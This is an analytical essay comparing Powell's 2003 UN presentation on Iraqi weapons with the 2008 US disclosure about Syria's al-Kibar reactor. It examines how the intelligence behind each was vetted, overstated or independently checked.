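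Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, defected in 1995. Powell told the Council that documents inspectors collected after the defection had forced Iraq to admit making four tons of VX, a nerve agent. The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) points out that Kamel also told UN officials he had ordered the destruction of all the chemical weapons, and said on CNN that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction left. Kamel was not an ideal witness, because he had organised the hiding of Iraq's nuclear documents and equipment in 1991, but Powell gave the Council only the part of his story that helped the American case. Powell said in 2006 that he had not known about Kamel's other statements.

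### Tubes, magnets and trucks

American agencies learned in March 2001 that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy, and they later obtained samples from a shipment on its way there. The CIA decided the tubes were for centrifuges. It became more confident when Army specialists in conventional weapons advised that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, disagreed. It thought Iraq could have adapted the tubes for centrifuges but more probably wanted them for an 81-millimetre rocket. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research and the IAEA agreed with the Department of Energy.

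Powell told the Council that most American experts thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for centrifuges. Most of the agencies did think so, but the Energy Department, which knew the most about centrifuges, disagreed. It still believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, because of other evidence such as attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines.

According to the Commission, the CIA went wrong because its analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge and set aside the evidence that they were better suited to rockets. The tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story". After that, they could count evidence for rockets as evidence of deception, so Iraq could hardly have produced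 anything to change their minds.

The Commission found the same habit in the agencies' work on Iraq's other weapons. Analysts had started from a reasonable hypothesis, that Iraq was probably still hiding something, and over time they came to presume it was true. In effect, they wanted proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. In 2002 they feared underestimating Iraq again, with some reason, because after the 1991 Gulf War they had discovered that its nuclear programme was far larger than they had thought.

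Powell's own argument about the tubes was that Iraq wanted them made to a much finer tolerance than the United States required for comparable rockets. This was wrong, and the State Department's intelligence bureau had objected to it in a memo of 3 February. The Mark 66, an American air-launched rocket, used the same alloy and had similar tolerances, and its specifications were not secret. The CIA preferred to compare the tubes with the Astros, a rocket with much looser tolerances. The bureau answered that the Astros did not use high-strength aluminium, and that Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian air-launched one. The bureau was willing to let Powell call the Iraqi tolerances suspiciously tight, but he kept the stronger claim.

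After the war, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq's effort to produce rockets best explained the tubes. Engineers wanted tighter specifications to make the rockets more accurate, and had changed the drawings so often that a military committee decided to return to the Italian design. Corrosion in badly stored tubes had caused misfires, which could account for the anodised coating that had puzzled Powell. The head of Iraq's old enrichment programme said that making centrifuge rotors from the tubes would have been possible but impractical.

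Some details fit the rocket explanation less well. Iraq had used lower-quality tubes in these rockets before, and just before the war it was accepting poorer Iraqi-made tubes while still trying to import better ones. The Survey Group attributed this largely to inefficiency and fear. The head of military industry made unreasonable demands, and engineers tightened specifications partly to look effective. An analyst in Washington could easily have missed that explanation because it had nothing to do with the technical requirements of rockets or centrifuges.

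Powell's point about the magnets was irrelevant. Iraq wanted a plant that would make magnets weighing 20 to 30 grams, and no earlier intelligence assessment had compared these with the magnets in Iraq's old centrifuges. Two of the old designs used magnets of about 24 grams, but those were made of samarium and cobalt. The new plant would have used a weaker alloy of aluminium, nickel and cobalt, and the old magnets of that alloy weighed 60 grams. The old centrifuges also had carbon-fibre tubes 146 millimetres across, so nobody could infer from their magnets what a centrifuge built from 81-millimetre tubes would need.

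The truck caravan that Powell showed at a "biological weapons-related facility" was at the Amiriyah Serum and Vaccine Institute, where he said American analysts almost never saw one. An analyst at the agency that interpreted the pictures had reviewed older images and thought the activity was routine, as did several of his colleagues. He raised this informally with his supervisors, considered it a minor difference of opinion, and was surprised to hear about the trucks in Powell's speech. The analyst responsible for Amiriyah then did his own review and still found the activity unusual, which remained the agency's official view. Powell may therefore have been right that the trucks were rare. But nobody had told him that the agency's own analysts disagreed, and the agency had no procedure for an independent review.

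The analysts had also offered an innocent explanation for the scraped ground at al-Musayyib. They reported that ammunition depots commonly cleared ground as a fire precaution, although doing so could also hide evidence of chemical weapons. Powell mentioned only the possibility that Iraq was hiding evidence.

The "decontamination vehicles" had an equally ordinary explanation. The State Department's bureau warned that they were water trucks with legitimate uses, and that a fire safety truck was common when an army moved explosives. Jorn Siljeholm, a Norwegian inspector, told the Associated Press in March 2003 that whenever information led UN teams to such vehicles, they turned out to be water or fire trucks. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that analysts had already used sightings of these trucks to judge that Iraq's chemical stockpile was growing.

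The agencies disagreed even about the drone, which Cirincione had thought the most convincing exhibit. Air Force analysts thought Iraq had designed its small drones to carry cameras and jammers, and they wrote in a footnote to the October estimate that delivering biological weapons was a possible but unlikely mission. The Senate committee found that this footnote reflected the intelligence better than the estimate's main judgement did.

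### Stronger in the telling

Powell admitted that experts disagreed about the tubes, but he did not mention the Air Force's dissent on the drones. He also left out the agencies' uncertainty. In their October estimate, they had only moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but Powell said he had no doubt. They also explained in the estimate that they had no direct evidence for their figure of up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles and had inferred it from gaps in Iraq's accounting. Powell attributed the same figure to numerous reports from sources inside Iraq.

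In one passage Powell presented a single report as if it were several. He said "we know from sources" that a missile brigade outside Baghdad was hiding launchers and biological warheads in palm groves and was to move them every one to four weeks. When the Senate committee asked for the evidence, it received one CIA report, dated 11 January 2003, which mentioned an "unknown biological agent". In Iraq's letter of 19 February, Aldouri and Sabri wrote that the detail about the palm groves came from an interview with the brigade's commander about how he had saved his missiles from bombing in 1991. They did not say where the interview had appeared.

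The dates at al-Musayyib were a more serious problem. Powell's photograph of vehicles there was from May 2002, but the only human-source report the committee received described movements between early August and early November, so neither confirmed the other. Powell also said that Iraq had used the site for at least three years to send chemical weapons to the field. State Department speechwriters had based that claim on a CIA note about "movement activity" as early as 1999, but the intelligence showed possible chemical shipments only in the spring of 2002.

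Powell could also mislead the Council while repeating a report accurately. He said that, according to sources, Saddam Hussein had recently authorised his commanders to use chemical weapons, and the committee confirmed that the agencies had such reports. But the Survey Group found no substantial stockpile of these weapons.

Anyone could compare Powell's version of the intercepts with the translation his own department had released. His changes to the order about the scrap areas were deliberate. According to Bob Woodward's book *Plan of Attack*, as quoted by The Intercept, Powell had decided to add his own interpretation to the rehearsed script. The Intercept calls the result fabricated evidence.

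The CIA's post-war investigation reported that on 25 January 2003, five days before the recorded conversation, an Iraqi official told Republican Guard leaders to sign documents saying their units had no weapons of mass destruction. The government would hold them responsible if inspectors found any. An order to search the scrap heaps fits these instructions well. But the investigators also wrote that commanders formed committees to ensure that their units "retained no evidence of old WMD", so Powell's reading can't be entirely ruled out.

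The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the recording about the "modified vehicle" was strong evidence that Iraq was hiding a banned vehicle. Officials then cut some identifying details from the transcript to protect sources and methods, which made the recording more alarming. The bureau complained that the shortened text suggested longer-range missiles, whereas the evidence pointed more towards anti-aircraft missiles.

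Many people encountered Powell's interpretation of the "nerve agents" recording as a quotation from it. In *The Proof Is in the Padding*, a pre-invasion article, Baker found that a news summary in the online magazine Slate had printed "Don't give any evidence that we have these horrible agents" as the Iraqi officer's own words. Baker had believed it until he checked the transcript. He pointed out that the real order might have concerned only an old manual.

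### How the State Department vetted the speech

In December 2002, the National Security Council asked the CIA to respond to Iraq's weapons declaration, and that response became the first draft of the speech. CIA officials learned only on 28 January that Powell would deliver it. He and his staff then spent several days at CIA headquarters arguing over the text. A State Department officer remembered a rule against including anything from a single source, but two of the CIA participants told the Senate committee that they knew of no such rule.

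The State Department's intelligence bureau graded the strength of the evidence in the draft on 31 January. It gave five stars to a "smoking gun" and one to a claim that was plausible but not strong, and marked worse claims "WEAK". The bureau found 38 items weak or unsubstantiated, and Powell's team removed or changed 28 of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell’s U.N. Speech on Iraq* (2004) described some of the removed material. Powell would have cited marks on a man's arm as evidence that Iraq experimented on prisoners. He would also have said that he could deform one of the aluminium tubes by rolling it under his hand, which Energy Department engineers said was untrue.

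Powell kept other claims that the bureau had doubted. He told the Council that Iraqi intelligence agents had replaced the experts at one facility. The bureau did not believe that agents could pose as weapons scientists, because the inspectors who interviewed them would often be experts in subjects such as nuclear physics or microbiology. Powell also kept a story about a dozen experts under house arrest, which the bureau had called "highly questionable".

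In its second memo, on 3 February, the bureau called the new draft "vastly improved". By the Senate committee's count, four of its main concerns remained:

- Powell often presented what human sources had said as fact, using phrases such as "we know that".
- He said that Iraqi agents were driving important files around the country in cars.
- He said that a missile brigade was dispersing biological warheads.
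- He said that the tubes' tolerances far exceeded American requirements for comparable rockets.

The bureau was good at spotting implausible claims but less able to catch plausible lies. The Los Angeles Times noted that the bureau did not challenge the claim about mobile laboratories. Its analysts did not know about the CIA adviser who had met Curveball, and they shared the general belief about Iraq. In the same memo, they suggested that Powell ask why anyone should trust Iraq about recent activity when it was still lying about the past.

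The Intercept argues that Powell consciously deceived the world. The sentence about tolerances is the best evidence for this, because his department had corrected it in writing two days earlier. The charge is much weaker for the mobile laboratories. Nobody passed on to him the warnings about Curveball or the major, and a senior intelligence officer who worked on the speech said the CIA agreed with all the intelligence in the final draft. Powell complained in 2005 that some people in the intelligence agencies had known sources were bad and "didn't speak up". He was right about the sources, but his own analysts had objected to several other claims.

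Senate investigators lacked some of the documents that might settle what Powell knew. The CIA refused to give them its first versions of the presentation, according to the Los Angeles Times. Their committee did not ask for the document, more than 40 pages long, in which Vice President Dick Cheney's office had set out the case it wanted Powell to make.

### What the inspectors could test

Nine days after the speech, the chief UN inspector gave the Council a mixed report. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) said his teams had carried out more than 400 unannounced inspections at more than 300 sites. They had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. The samples they had screened so far were consistent with Iraq's declarations. Blix had also seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance when inspectors were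 coming, which weakened Powell's suspicion of a tip-off at Taji.

An Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Blix told the Council not to jump to the conclusion that the agent existed, but he did not rule it out. The published evidence supported this position better than it supported Powell's certainty. Blix also explained why intelligence alone could not settle the question. Governments had sources that inspectors lacked, but inspectors could report only on evidence that they could examine themselves and present publicly. Intelligence had led them to nuclear documents in a private home, but in other cases to sites that held nothing banned.

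Iraq's written reply gave outsiders some specific points to check. Aldouri and Sabri said the new missile-engine test stand had a large exhaust vent because engines lay horizontally during tests, and that its roof was there to keep out the weather. They cited the IAEA's January report that the tubes' specifications appeared consistent with copying a rocket. But they also blamed Iran for the gas that had killed Kurds at Halabja, so readers had good reason not to accept any of Iraq's claims without an independent check.

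The IAEA's check of the nuclear claims was the most thorough. ElBaradei reported to the Council on 7 March, in a statement the agency published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. His centrifuge experts examined design documents, purchase records, minutes of committee meetings and samples of the tubes, and interviewed Iraqis who had worked on the project. They learned that Iraq had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. When the copies performed badly, a series of committees changed the specifications. The inspectors concluded that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges, and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

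The inspectors also found that magnets Iraq had bought went into missile guidance systems, electricity meters and field telephones. None of the magnets that Iraq had declared could be used directly in a centrifuge bearing. ElBaradei still wanted to monitor any future magnet production, because Iraq probably had the skill to make magnets suitable for centrifuges. After 218 inspections at 141 sites, he reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

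The same report rejected a claim that Powell had left out of his speech, that Iraq had recently tried to buy uranium from Niger. Inspectors compared the format, contents and signatures of the documents behind the claim with those of genuine letters from Niger's government, and concluded that the documents were not authentic. Kerr reports that the CIA agreed four days later. Analysts in the State Department's intelligence bureau had suspected in October 2002 that the documents were fake.

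Inspectors were much less able to check the chemical and biological claims. Iraq had poured away anthrax and VX years earlier, and in February it proposed chemical tests of the ground to show how much. Blix's experts were not very hopeful that the tests could measure the quantities. Iraq also named 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991, and interviews with them might have helped. The UN inspectors reported after the war that Iraq had made a considerable effort to prove it had destroyed its VX, and that a soil study had supported its account of the anthrax. According to the Associated Press, Iraq had also listed witnesses to the amounts of anthrax, but the war began before inspectors could interview them.

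By 7 March, 13 days before the invasion began, an agency with inspectors in Iraq had given the Council a detailed public answer to Powell's nuclear case.

### The missiles

Powell was right that one of Iraq's missiles, the al-Samoud 2, could fly farther than the 150 kilometres the Council allowed. Blix reported that UNMOVIC's experts and specialists from several countries had studied Iraq's own data and unanimously agreed that it could. He also confirmed that Iraq had illegally imported 380 rocket engines, which Iraq said were for this missile. The Commission called the finding on missile ranges just about the only thing the agencies had got right.

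The claim about these missiles was easier to check because Iraq had declared them and supplied test data, and because experts could calculate their range without trusting a defector or guessing at motives. Powell's other missile claims had less support from the experts before the war. They needed more information about the al-Fatah, which he had also called illegal. Their findings on the new test stand fell well short of Powell's conclusion. They found that it could handle engines more powerful than the imported ones, but they had not linked it to any banned activity.

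### The dispute over political pressure

Both inquiries looked for signs that politicians had made analysts change their conclusions, and neither found any. Analysts unanimously told the Commission that political pressure had not made them change a judgement. The Commission blamed poor information and poor analysis. Kerr reports that three Democratic senators on the Intelligence Committee disagreed, arguing that officials had pressured analysts by announcing conclusions before the October estimate was ready and by repeatedly asking them to revise their work. Cheney, for example, had already said publicly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones.

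The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate suggested undue influence but did not prove it. The Commission attributed at least part of the shift to the discovery of the tubes in 2001 and to analysts' fear of underestimating Iraq again. Both explanations could be right, and an analyst who felt the pressure of a coming war might not have recognised its effect on his judgement.

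The history of the speech suggests a less direct kind of influence. In December the National Security Council found the CIA's draft short of detail and asked for more. On 24 January it asked for more material because it thought the nuclear case was weak. Neither request required analysts to change their minds, but repeatedly asking for evidence on one side makes a speech sound stronger even if every analyst answers honestly.

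In a second phase of its work, the Senate committee examined whether politicians had described the intelligence fairly. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reports that the committee compared five major speeches, including Powell's, with the intelligence behind them. The committee concluded in 2008 that the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or even non-existent.

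## What did the United States release about al-Kibar in 2008?

The Bush administration released its evidence about al-Kibar on one day, 24 April 2008. Intelligence officials first briefed congressional committees in closed sessions. Late in the afternoon, unnamed officials showed reporters slides and a narrated video, 11 minutes long according to PBS NewsHour's *Analysts Mull N. Korea's Link to Syrian Nuclear Site*, and gave them copies of the video. That night the State Department's *Syria's clandestine nuclear program* (2008), a cable to every American embassy, gave diplomats talking points for their host governments.

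At midday, a reporter reminded White House press secretary Dana Perino that the administration had been wrong about Iraq's weapons and asked why anyone should believe the new information. Perino would not discuss the information while members of Congress were still hearing the evidence (Perino, 2008, *Press Briefing by Dana Perino*).

The video that officials released showed less than the press had expected. PBS NewsHour's *U.S. to Illustrate N. Korea-Syria Nuclear Ties* (2008) repeated newspaper reports of a video, shot inside the building, showing North Koreans among the workers. The actual video was more like a slide show of still photographs, satellite images and computer graphics. The Star Tribune's *North Korea's secret work with Syria was 'potentially destabilizing,' CIA says* reported that officials confirmed it had no moving images of the site and no North Korean workers. The following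 week, Krieger's Jerusalem Post article *Bush* still described footage of North Koreans inside the compound.

### Photographs of a reactor under construction

In 2001, American agencies noticed contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians. When analysts reread older reports, they dated the cooperation to about 1997. By 2003 they thought it was probably nuclear, but did not know what the two countries were building or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria, searched satellite images of the area, and found a large unexplained building near the Euphrates.

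The satellite images did not show what the building was for. Its exterior was already complete in every good image the agencies had. The agencies could see no heavy electricity supply, no large ventilation system and, most importantly, no cooling system. In the spring of 2007, the United States obtained dozens of ground-level photographs of the building, inside and out, at different stages of construction.

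The officials said these showed a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor. In such a reactor, graphite slows the neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction, and carbon dioxide carries away the heat. Some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which a separate plant can extract for use in bombs.

One photograph showed the reactor's steel liner before workers installed it. Small pipes ran over the outside, and the narrator said that water in them would protect the surrounding concrete from heat and radiation. Another photograph showed the liner in place inside an unfinished concrete vessel. A third showed vertical tubes at the top of the vessel before workers poured concrete around them. The tubes were for fuel and control rods, which regulate the reaction.

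The agencies had also used the photographs to build a three-dimensional computer model of the reactor, and the video switched between the photographs and the model to show where each part belonged. The model was an interpretation, like Powell's drawings of mobile laboratories, but viewers could compare parts of it with photographs.

The cooling system became visible only late in construction. Satellite images and ground photographs together showed pipes running up a canyon from the Euphrates to an underground tank. Pumps would have sent the water through heat exchangers in the building, and a separate pipe would have returned it to the river. In a speech that September, *Director's Remarks at the Los Angeles World Affairs Council*, CIA director Hayden (2008) said that these pipes would soon have led his analysts to the right answer even without the photographs. But he was speaking with hindsight,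 and pipes from a river might also supply a power station or a water-treatment plant, both of which his analysts had considered.

### Matching the inside to the outside

The interior photographs did not by themselves show where the reactor was, so one official explained how analysts had matched them to the building in the desert. The analysts started from a crawl space visible behind the reactor tubes and followed it from picture to picture to an outer wall. That wall had windows, and a ventilation duct ran out through one of them. A satellite image showed a duct coming out of the same window. The official told reporters that the doors, windows and holes in the wall all matched.

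This was the most important step in the argument, because the agencies had no good satellite images from earlier in the construction. Only the ground photographs showed what the Syrians had put inside before closing up the building. A forger could have copied the exterior from a satellite image, but he would also have had to invent an interior that fitted every opening from several angles.

Reporters could compare the pairs of images in the video, but they had to trust the officials about the rest. In the Federation of American Scientists' transcript, the official says that the chain works for someone with "access to the wealth of photographs that we had", and the reporters had only a selection.

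### The comparison with Yongbyon

The video showed the Syrian tubes beside those of the reactor at Yongbyon, which had made the plutonium for North Korea's bombs. The openings were arranged similarly. The narrator judged that the two reactors were similar in size and capacity, and said that only North Korea had built this type in the past 35 years. The Washington Times reported that the designs were identical, a stronger claim than the officials had made.

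Another pair of pictures showed that the building at al-Kibar originally had much the same outline as the one at Yongbyon. The Syrians later added thin curtain walls and a light roof, which turned it into the nondescript block that appeared in satellite images. The disguise helped explain why analysts had looked at the building for so long without recognising it.

One reporter pointed out that Yongbyon followed the design of Calder Hall, a British reactor from the 1950s, and that this design had long been available, so Syria might have obtained the technology without North Korean help. The official did not address the point about the design. He cited a decade of evidence that the two countries had cooperated, and things the agencies had detected since the strike. The resemblance to Yongbyon was therefore strong evidence that the building was a reactor, but weaker evidence that North Korea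 had helped to build it.

Reporters saw one photograph that directly supported the North Korean connection. It showed Chon Chibu, who ran the plant that made Yongbyon's fuel, with Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. *Intel Experts*, Gjelten's report for NPR, described the two men posing cheerfully on a city street. Officials were certain the photograph was taken in Syria because a car behind the men had Syrian number plates, but it had no date. It established that the two men had met in Syria but did not show that they had discussed a reactor.

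For the other evidence of North Korean help, the public had only the officials' word:

- Senior staff from Yongbyon had visited Syria several times before construction began in 2001.
- In 2002 North Korea had looked for a component for a gas-cooled reactor, which the agencies believed was for Syria.
- A North Korean nuclear organisation had reportedly helped to move cargo from North Korea in 2006, probably to al-Kibar.
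- North Korean nuclear officials had been in the region early and late in 2007, and a high-level delegation had arrived soon after the strike.

In *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, an article for Arms Control Today, Crail noted that the officials did not say whether they knew what the cargo was. He also found that the CIA never mentioned North Korea as a possible supplier of nuclear technology to Syria in its unclassified reports to Congress between 2001 and 2006, although in one it raised the possibility of help from the Pakistani trafficker A. Q. Khan.

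### Ruling out other uses

The officials then argued that the building could not be anything else. It had no power lines or switching equipment, so its purpose was not to generate electricity. An oil-fired power station would have needed turbines and fuel storage. No pipes led away from the site for irrigation or water treatment.

They were vaguer about research, saying only that the reactor was less suitable for it than nuclear facilities Syria had already made public. Crail noticed how little detail they gave. This mattered because research was the most obvious peaceful purpose for a reactor that produced no electricity. But a peaceful research reactor would not have needed a false roof, and Syria would still have had to declare it to the IAEA.

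Reporters heard that the agencies had examined other hypotheses, but not how they had done so. Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, based on interviews with former officials, describes two "red teams", outsiders who check or attack a conclusion. One was a single private analyst with a security clearance, assigned to argue that the building was a reactor. He received the photographs and satellite images but not the location, and within days he told officials that the building was a North Korean reactor.

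Hayden told the other team, made up of senior CIA weapons analysts, to prove that the building was something else. They spent about a week considering chemical weapons, missiles and even a vanity project of President Bashar al-Assad, but none of these could explain the interior photographs. Hayden recalled that the best-supported alternative was a fake reactor, which Assad might have built because he wanted someone to bomb it.

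The second exercise is much more informative than the first, because an analyst who has to argue that something is a reactor will probably find that it looks like one. In the second, experienced analysts spent a week looking for another explanation and could only suggest an imitation reactor, so the original claim survived a serious test. The CIA's analysts had failed to apply this kind of test to the aluminium tubes in Iraq.

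### What Syria's demolition exposed

The Israeli strike collapsed the reactor hall and the light walls and roof around it. Syrian crews covered the exposed vessel with tarpaulins, did much of their work at night, and opened holes in the building, probably to remove heavy equipment. On 10 October 2007 they blew up what was left.

The explosion removed the weaker parts of the building and left the reinforced concrete. Satellite images then showed the reactor vessel, the shielded rooms for the heat exchangers and what was probably a pool for spent fuel. The officials said their positions matched the computer model.

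This check was valuable because it did not depend on whoever had taken the photographs. Anyone who forged them in early 2007 would have had to guess the layout of heavy concrete rooms that nobody could see from above until October. But the officials did not say when they had finished the model, and the agreement would mean less if they had adjusted it after the demolition.

The administration also treated the clean-up as evidence. By late October the Syrians had buried the debris, and they later put a metal-framed building on top of it. They also began preparing a pipeline from the site's pumps to a water-treatment plant a few kilometres away, which the officials took for another attempt at disguise. The State Department's cable called Syria's conduct "compelling proof that it has something to hide". The conduct did show that, but a government might also hide the remains of a secret military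 site that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Three days after the briefing, Assad said that al-Kibar had been a military site.

### Why officials had low confidence in a conclusion they believed

The officials gave reporters four confidence levels, the last of which was low confidence in a weapons programme. Hayden had given Bush the same four in the summer of 2007.

Hayden (2011) defended the last label in The Washington Post after the journalist Bob Woodward wrote about it. He said he had told Bush plainly that al-Kibar was part of a nuclear weapons programme, reasoning that Syria would not otherwise have taken such a risk. The missing parts included a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, and work on a warhead. At the 2008 briefing, an official had contrasted a clinical diagnosis with "a powerful chain of logic".

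A reporter pointed out a gap in that chain. Yongbyon had a reprocessing plant right next to it, but the officials had shown nothing similar in Syria. An official replied that there was no such plant in the al-Kibar region. Another reporter asked whether Syria had one anywhere, or was building one, and got no answer. One of the officials conceded, "This makes no sense without that," and the reporter said that this was the hardest part of the evidence to accept.

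The United States also released nothing about where Syria would get fuel for the reactor. A reporter asked whether Syria was mining uranium and, if not, where it would have got any. The official answering asked a colleague if there was anything they could share, and the colleague said, "No, sir." According to Crail, Syria had extracted a little uranium from phosphates, but only in small-scale experiments, and it would still have needed to turn natural uranium into fuel rods or buy them.

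The officials said that in August 2007 the reactor was "nearing operational capability", which they explained as weeks and possibly months away. They meant that the Syrians had finished everything a satellite could see. Once the pumps had access to river water, the agencies had to assume that the reactor could start at any time. That was sensible caution, but the phrase was less alarming than it sounded, because the reactor could not start without fuel and the officials could offer no evidence about when fuel would arrive.

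None of this made a peaceful purpose likely. A country planning a weapons programme might build the reactor first and the reprocessing plant later, or put the plant somewhere else. The nuclear expert Joseph Cirincione, who had found Powell's case incomplete in 2003, told NPR that the administration had made a good case for a reactor, but that a reactor alone did not give Syria the ability to make a bomb. The officials had considered whether North Korea was building the reactor for its own use, as a secret replacement for Yongbyon. They concluded that it was for Syria and North Korea was helping for cash.

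The next month, *Cloak and stagger*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, criticised the CIA's "linguistic fumbling". It said the officials had gone to great lengths to show that al-Kibar was a disguised copy of North Korea's plutonium reactor, then declared low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. The criticism is fair about the wording, but a higher confidence rating would have hidden the gaps in the evidence. Reporters could ask good questions about reprocessing partly because the officials had told them where the evidence was weak.

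The label may have confused Bush as well as reporters. By Zenko's account, Bush refused Israel's request to bomb the site because his agencies would not say it was a weapons programme, although Hayden remembers saying that it was. The label may simply have been a convenient reason to refuse, since Zenko also writes that Bush was mainly worried about the consequences of attacking another Muslim country. Woodward suggested that the intelligence had been shaped to discourage a strike, which Hayden denied.

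### What the officials kept back

The officials would not say who had taken the photographs, when, or how the United States had got them. They said only that the interior pictures were taken at different times. NPR reported that a spy inside the facility was said to have taken the photographs. Dates would have helped outside experts follow the construction, but they might also have helped Syria work out who had photographed the reactor hall.

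The officials also declined to say how much Syria had paid North Korea. When a reporter asked whether any other pictures showed North Koreans at the site, an official began, "There are some," then corrected himself and said there was "none more compelling" than what he had shown. A former senior CIA official later told Zenko that the interior photographs included what appeared to be North Korean workers. If he remembered correctly, the government withheld pictures that would have strengthened the claim in which it had only medium confidence at the time of the strike.

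Israel's part in the intelligence was less secret than the briefing implied. The officials in Washington would say only that they had "acquired" the photographs, but the State Department authorised embassies in a cable to tell foreign governments, and reporters on background, that Israel had provided information about the reactor. According to the cable, American agencies had then spent months confirming that information with their own sources. The cable did not mention photographs, but Zenko writes that Israeli officials brought dozens of them to Washington in April 2007, some dating from before 2003. In a speech in September 2008, Hayden credited an unnamed "foreign partner" with first identifying the reactor.

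The officials said more about whether the United States had helped with the attack. They said it had exchanged intelligence on the site with its partners but had not supplied information that would have enabled Israel to target it.

### Seven months of silence

Hayden's 2011 article supports the administration's main explanation for the delay, its fear of Syrian retaliation. He recalled that CIA staff working on al-Kibar had adopted the slogan "No core, no war", and after the strike they had it stamped on a coin over a map of Syria. Few people in the government knew about the reactor, because a leak might have humiliated Assad publicly and pushed him to respond.

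By April 2008 the officials thought the danger had receded. Krieger reported that some Israeli defence officials disagreed and feared the release would embarrass Syria into attacking. Bill Gertz wrote in The Washington Times (2008) that the Israelis themselves technically owned the intelligence and had blocked its release since the autumn, but had later become more worried about a new conflict with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group.

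At a news conference five days after the release, Bush gave the same aims as his officials had (Public Papers of the Presidents, *The President's News Conference*, 2008). He wanted North Korea to understand that "we may know more about you than you think", and he used Syria's hidden programme as a warning about Iran. His message to Syria itself was mostly a complaint about its conduct in Iraq and Lebanon and its dealings with Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, and he hoped other countries would help address these problems.

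North Korea already knew that the United States was aware of its connection to Syria. According to the State Department's cable, American diplomats had raised the connection with Pyongyang in September 2007 and discussed it in the six-party talks, the negotiations over North Korea's nuclear programme that included China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. The North Koreans could still learn from the release how detailed the American evidence was, and the release also made the matter harder for any of the governments to ignore.

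Members of Congress were furious about how the administration had treated them. In *Statement by Chairman Reyes on Destruction of Syrian Nuclear Facility*, Reyes (2008) said he had asked for eight months that the whole House Intelligence Committee, which he chaired, be informed. The administration informed the committee only six hours before it told the press. Reyes called this inexcusable and a breach of the National Security Act, which requires the government to keep Congress "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Perino replied that the administration had met its obligations by briefing 22 members the previous autumn.

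Peter Hoekstra, the committee's senior Republican, was one of the 22. In October 2007, he and his colleague Ileana Ros-Lehtinen had argued in The Wall Street Journal that every member should receive the information. "We were used," he said after the April briefing, because the administration had "other agendas in mind". By that evening the administration had more or less admitted it, when one of the officials told reporters that disclosure could "advance a number of policy objectives". Neither Reyes nor Hoekstra disputed that the reactor had existed. Reyes treated it as established in his statement and called it evidence of a growing danger.

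Administration officials and congressional aides gave different accounts of the motives for the disclosure. The officials told Gertz that they were responding to pressure from Congress and to rising tension in the Middle East. The aides told him that the aim was to "inoculate" the six-party talks. Negotiators were working on a compromise that would let North Korea leave its dealings with Syria out of its formal nuclear declaration, and critics would have less to reveal later if the administration had already published the story. A Senate aide quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea-Syria nuclear ties to be told* said the administration held the committee briefings simply because it wanted members to hear the intelligence before it made some of it public.

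Others expected the release to damage the talks, including Klingner (2008), whose paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, *Playing "Whack-a-Mole" with North Korea*, predicted a "serious body blow". North Korea's reaction fits the inoculation theory somewhat better. Crail reported that Pyongyang knew the announcement was coming and did not respond publicly, apparently in keeping with a tentative agreement not to deny the American account. That is evidence of careful preparation, but it does not show that protecting the talks was the main reason for the timing.

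The delay made the claim harder to check. The IAEA had asked governments in October 2007 for any information about an undeclared Syrian reactor, but the United States did not share its evidence until the day it briefed the press. By then the Syrians had removed equipment from the site, buried the remains of the reactor and put up a new building over them.

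## How was the al-Kibar claim checked by outsiders?

For seven months after the Israeli strike, independent analysts had little to study except commercial satellite images. These showed a large, plain building near the Euphrates, and the building was gone in images from later that autumn. Some early observers pointed to a pumping station on the river and to the building's resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, according to *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026), an article on al-bab, a site about Arab politics. These clues were consistent with a reactor but didn't prove that the building was one.

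The IAEA also examined satellite images of the site that autumn, and Crail reported that the results were inconclusive. This check did not rely on American intelligence. Its failure is not surprising, since American agencies had not been able to identify the building from above either. Syria had cleared the site within weeks of the attack, so outsiders could reasonably conclude that it was hiding something, but they could not tell what it had removed.

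Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher who called the building the "Box on the Euphrates" (BoE), was one of the sceptics. He had doubted an earlier news report that Israel had photographs of it. In *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008), he changed his mind before he had seen the pictures, after newspapers described a reactor vessel under construction with openings for fuel rods like those at Yongbyon. He thought the building should now be presumed to be a reactor, provided that the provenance, interpretation and timing of the pictures were sound. Outsiders could study the interpretation once the pictures were public, but officials kept the provenance and timing secret.

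Lewis also asked where Syria planned to make the reactor's fuel and extract its plutonium, because he would have been surprised if it had relied on foreigners for either. Inspectors did not get a good answer for 18 years.

### Denials in Damascus and complaints in Vienna

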